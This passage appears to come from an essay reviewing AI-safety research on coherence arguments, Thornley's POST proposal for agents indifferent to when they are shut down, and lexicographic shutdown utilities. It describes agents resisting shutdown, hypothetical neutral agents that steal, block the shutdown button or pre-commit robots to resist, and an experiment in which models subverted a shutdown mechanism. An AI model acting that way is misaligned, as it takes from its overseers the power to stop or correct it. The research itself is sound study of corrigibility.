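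The argument is sound, as *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants, but it leaves open whether agents tend to become more goal-directed as they become more coherent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that they do. Suppose an agent wavers between ten and fifteen when deciding how many blue balls to trade for a red one. If it becomes coherent, it will more likely settle on twelve than start wanting to perform a peculiar sequence of trades. It will also waste less effort, much as a company gets more done when it stops changing its chief executive and reversing its policies. Becoming coherent would therefore usually strengthen the goals the agent already had.

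Bales suggests restricting the utility functions instead. AI systems might have fairly simple ones, perhaps because these are easier to compute. For example, a system that gains one unit of utility for every chess game won, at any time and place, has a reason to acquire resources and keep running. Training also tends to favor such utility functions, since developers often reward results, and a system that runs in circles will usually score badly.

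These are good reasons to expect AI systems to have goals, but the argument then depends mostly on them rather than on the coherence theorems. In a world without chance, the independence and continuity axioms would apply to almost nothing, yet the chess system would have just as much reason to avoid shutdown. The danger depends more on a system's goals and how well it can achieve them than on whether its preferences satisfy every axiom.

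### Agents that don't care how long they run

If AI systems need not have complete preferences, designers might be able to use the gaps in those preferences. Two theorems that assume completeness, one by Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015 and one by Thornley in 2024, imply that useful agents will rarely lack a preference about when they shut down. Under completeness, an agent with no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time must value the two exactly equally, so any small improvement to the longer run will make the agent prefer it.

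*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) therefore proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is roughly the agent's whole run, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent can prefer more paperclips to fewer when two trajectories have the same length, but it chooses randomly between trajectories of different lengths. To train agents to behave this way, developers give them less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and prevent them from remembering their earlier choices. Thornley and his colleagues found that the method works well for simple agents.

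In practice, every option leaves some chance of each trajectory length, so Thornley needs a further condition, that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to change their chances. For example, if you have no preference between the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel, you won't bribe the owner to favour one. He uses this condition and a version of POST for lotteries to prove that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths, a property he calls neutrality.

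Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it:

| | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average will resist shutdown, but a neutral agent will allow it, because allowing it yields more paperclips at either length. Thornley proves that neutral agents never resist when resisting makes them worse off at some length and better off at none. He expects this condition to hold in almost every case, because resisting uses up resources.

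With further assumptions, he shows that the agent adds up its expected utilities at each length and ignores the probabilities of the lengths. The agent can therefore invest, because earning nothing at the first step and $3 at the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, while earning $1 at the first step and nothing at the second scores 1 + 1 = 2.

The condition about not paying to change the chances is stronger than the ice-cream example suggests. Suppose the walker with the umbrella and the coat has a 0.9 chance of getting the umbrella and a 0.1 chance of getting the coat, and can pay 10p to reverse the chances. Paying raises her expected utility from 5.1 to 5.8 on the utility function that favours the coat, but lowers it from 5.9 to 5.0 on the other. She therefore has no preference against paying, which violates the condition. Thornley expects training to make agents satisfy the condition, since an agent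 that bribes a barista to get one of two identical coffees wastes its user's money. But the agent is indifferent between identical coffees, and what it learns from such cases may not carry over to preferential gaps.

Thornley also discusses several ways in which neutral agents could misbehave:

- Recklessness: Suppose working earns $1 now and almost certainly another $100 later, while stealing earns $2 now but will almost certainly lead to shutdown before the $100 arrives. Stealing pays more at either length, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that people can still shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing.
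- Accidental resistance: The agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. He recommends having several independent ways to shut it down.
- Advance commitments: Before a coin toss that affects its later earnings, the agent might build a robot that will resist shutdown if the result is favourable. This makes the longer run look better, because more of its probability then comes from favourable results. He answers that such commitments cost resources, and that the cheapest ones would probably be easy to notice.

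The last reply depends on the price. In Thornley's example, the agent won't pay $1 to build the robot, but by his formula it would pay anything less than about 42 cents. He also acknowledges that neutral agents violate independence, so the threat of money pumps might lead them to change their preferences. He expects such changes to be costly and difficult.

### Learning from people who can't decide

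Benavoli and colleagues consider gaps in people's preferences. They study an assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing what that utility is, and can either act or defer to the person. The robot always remains under the person's supervision if the person is fully rational, but if the person makes mistakes, the robot remains under supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what they want.

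Developers training language models often ask people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. People who can't compare them may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A system that assumes complete preferences will treat this as irrationality, which can weaken its reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want AI systems to allow for incomplete preferences in the people they learn from.

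They propose putting shutdown instructions on the top level of a system's utilities because, if disobedience merely subtracted 100 units of utility, a task worth 150 would justify it. As evidence of the danger, they cite an experiment in which models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

Lexicographic utilities remove this trade-off. Ties on the top level may be rare if that level counts the chance of disobeying later. If it records only whether an act disobeys an instruction already given, most acts will tie, and the system can choose among them by its lower-level goals.
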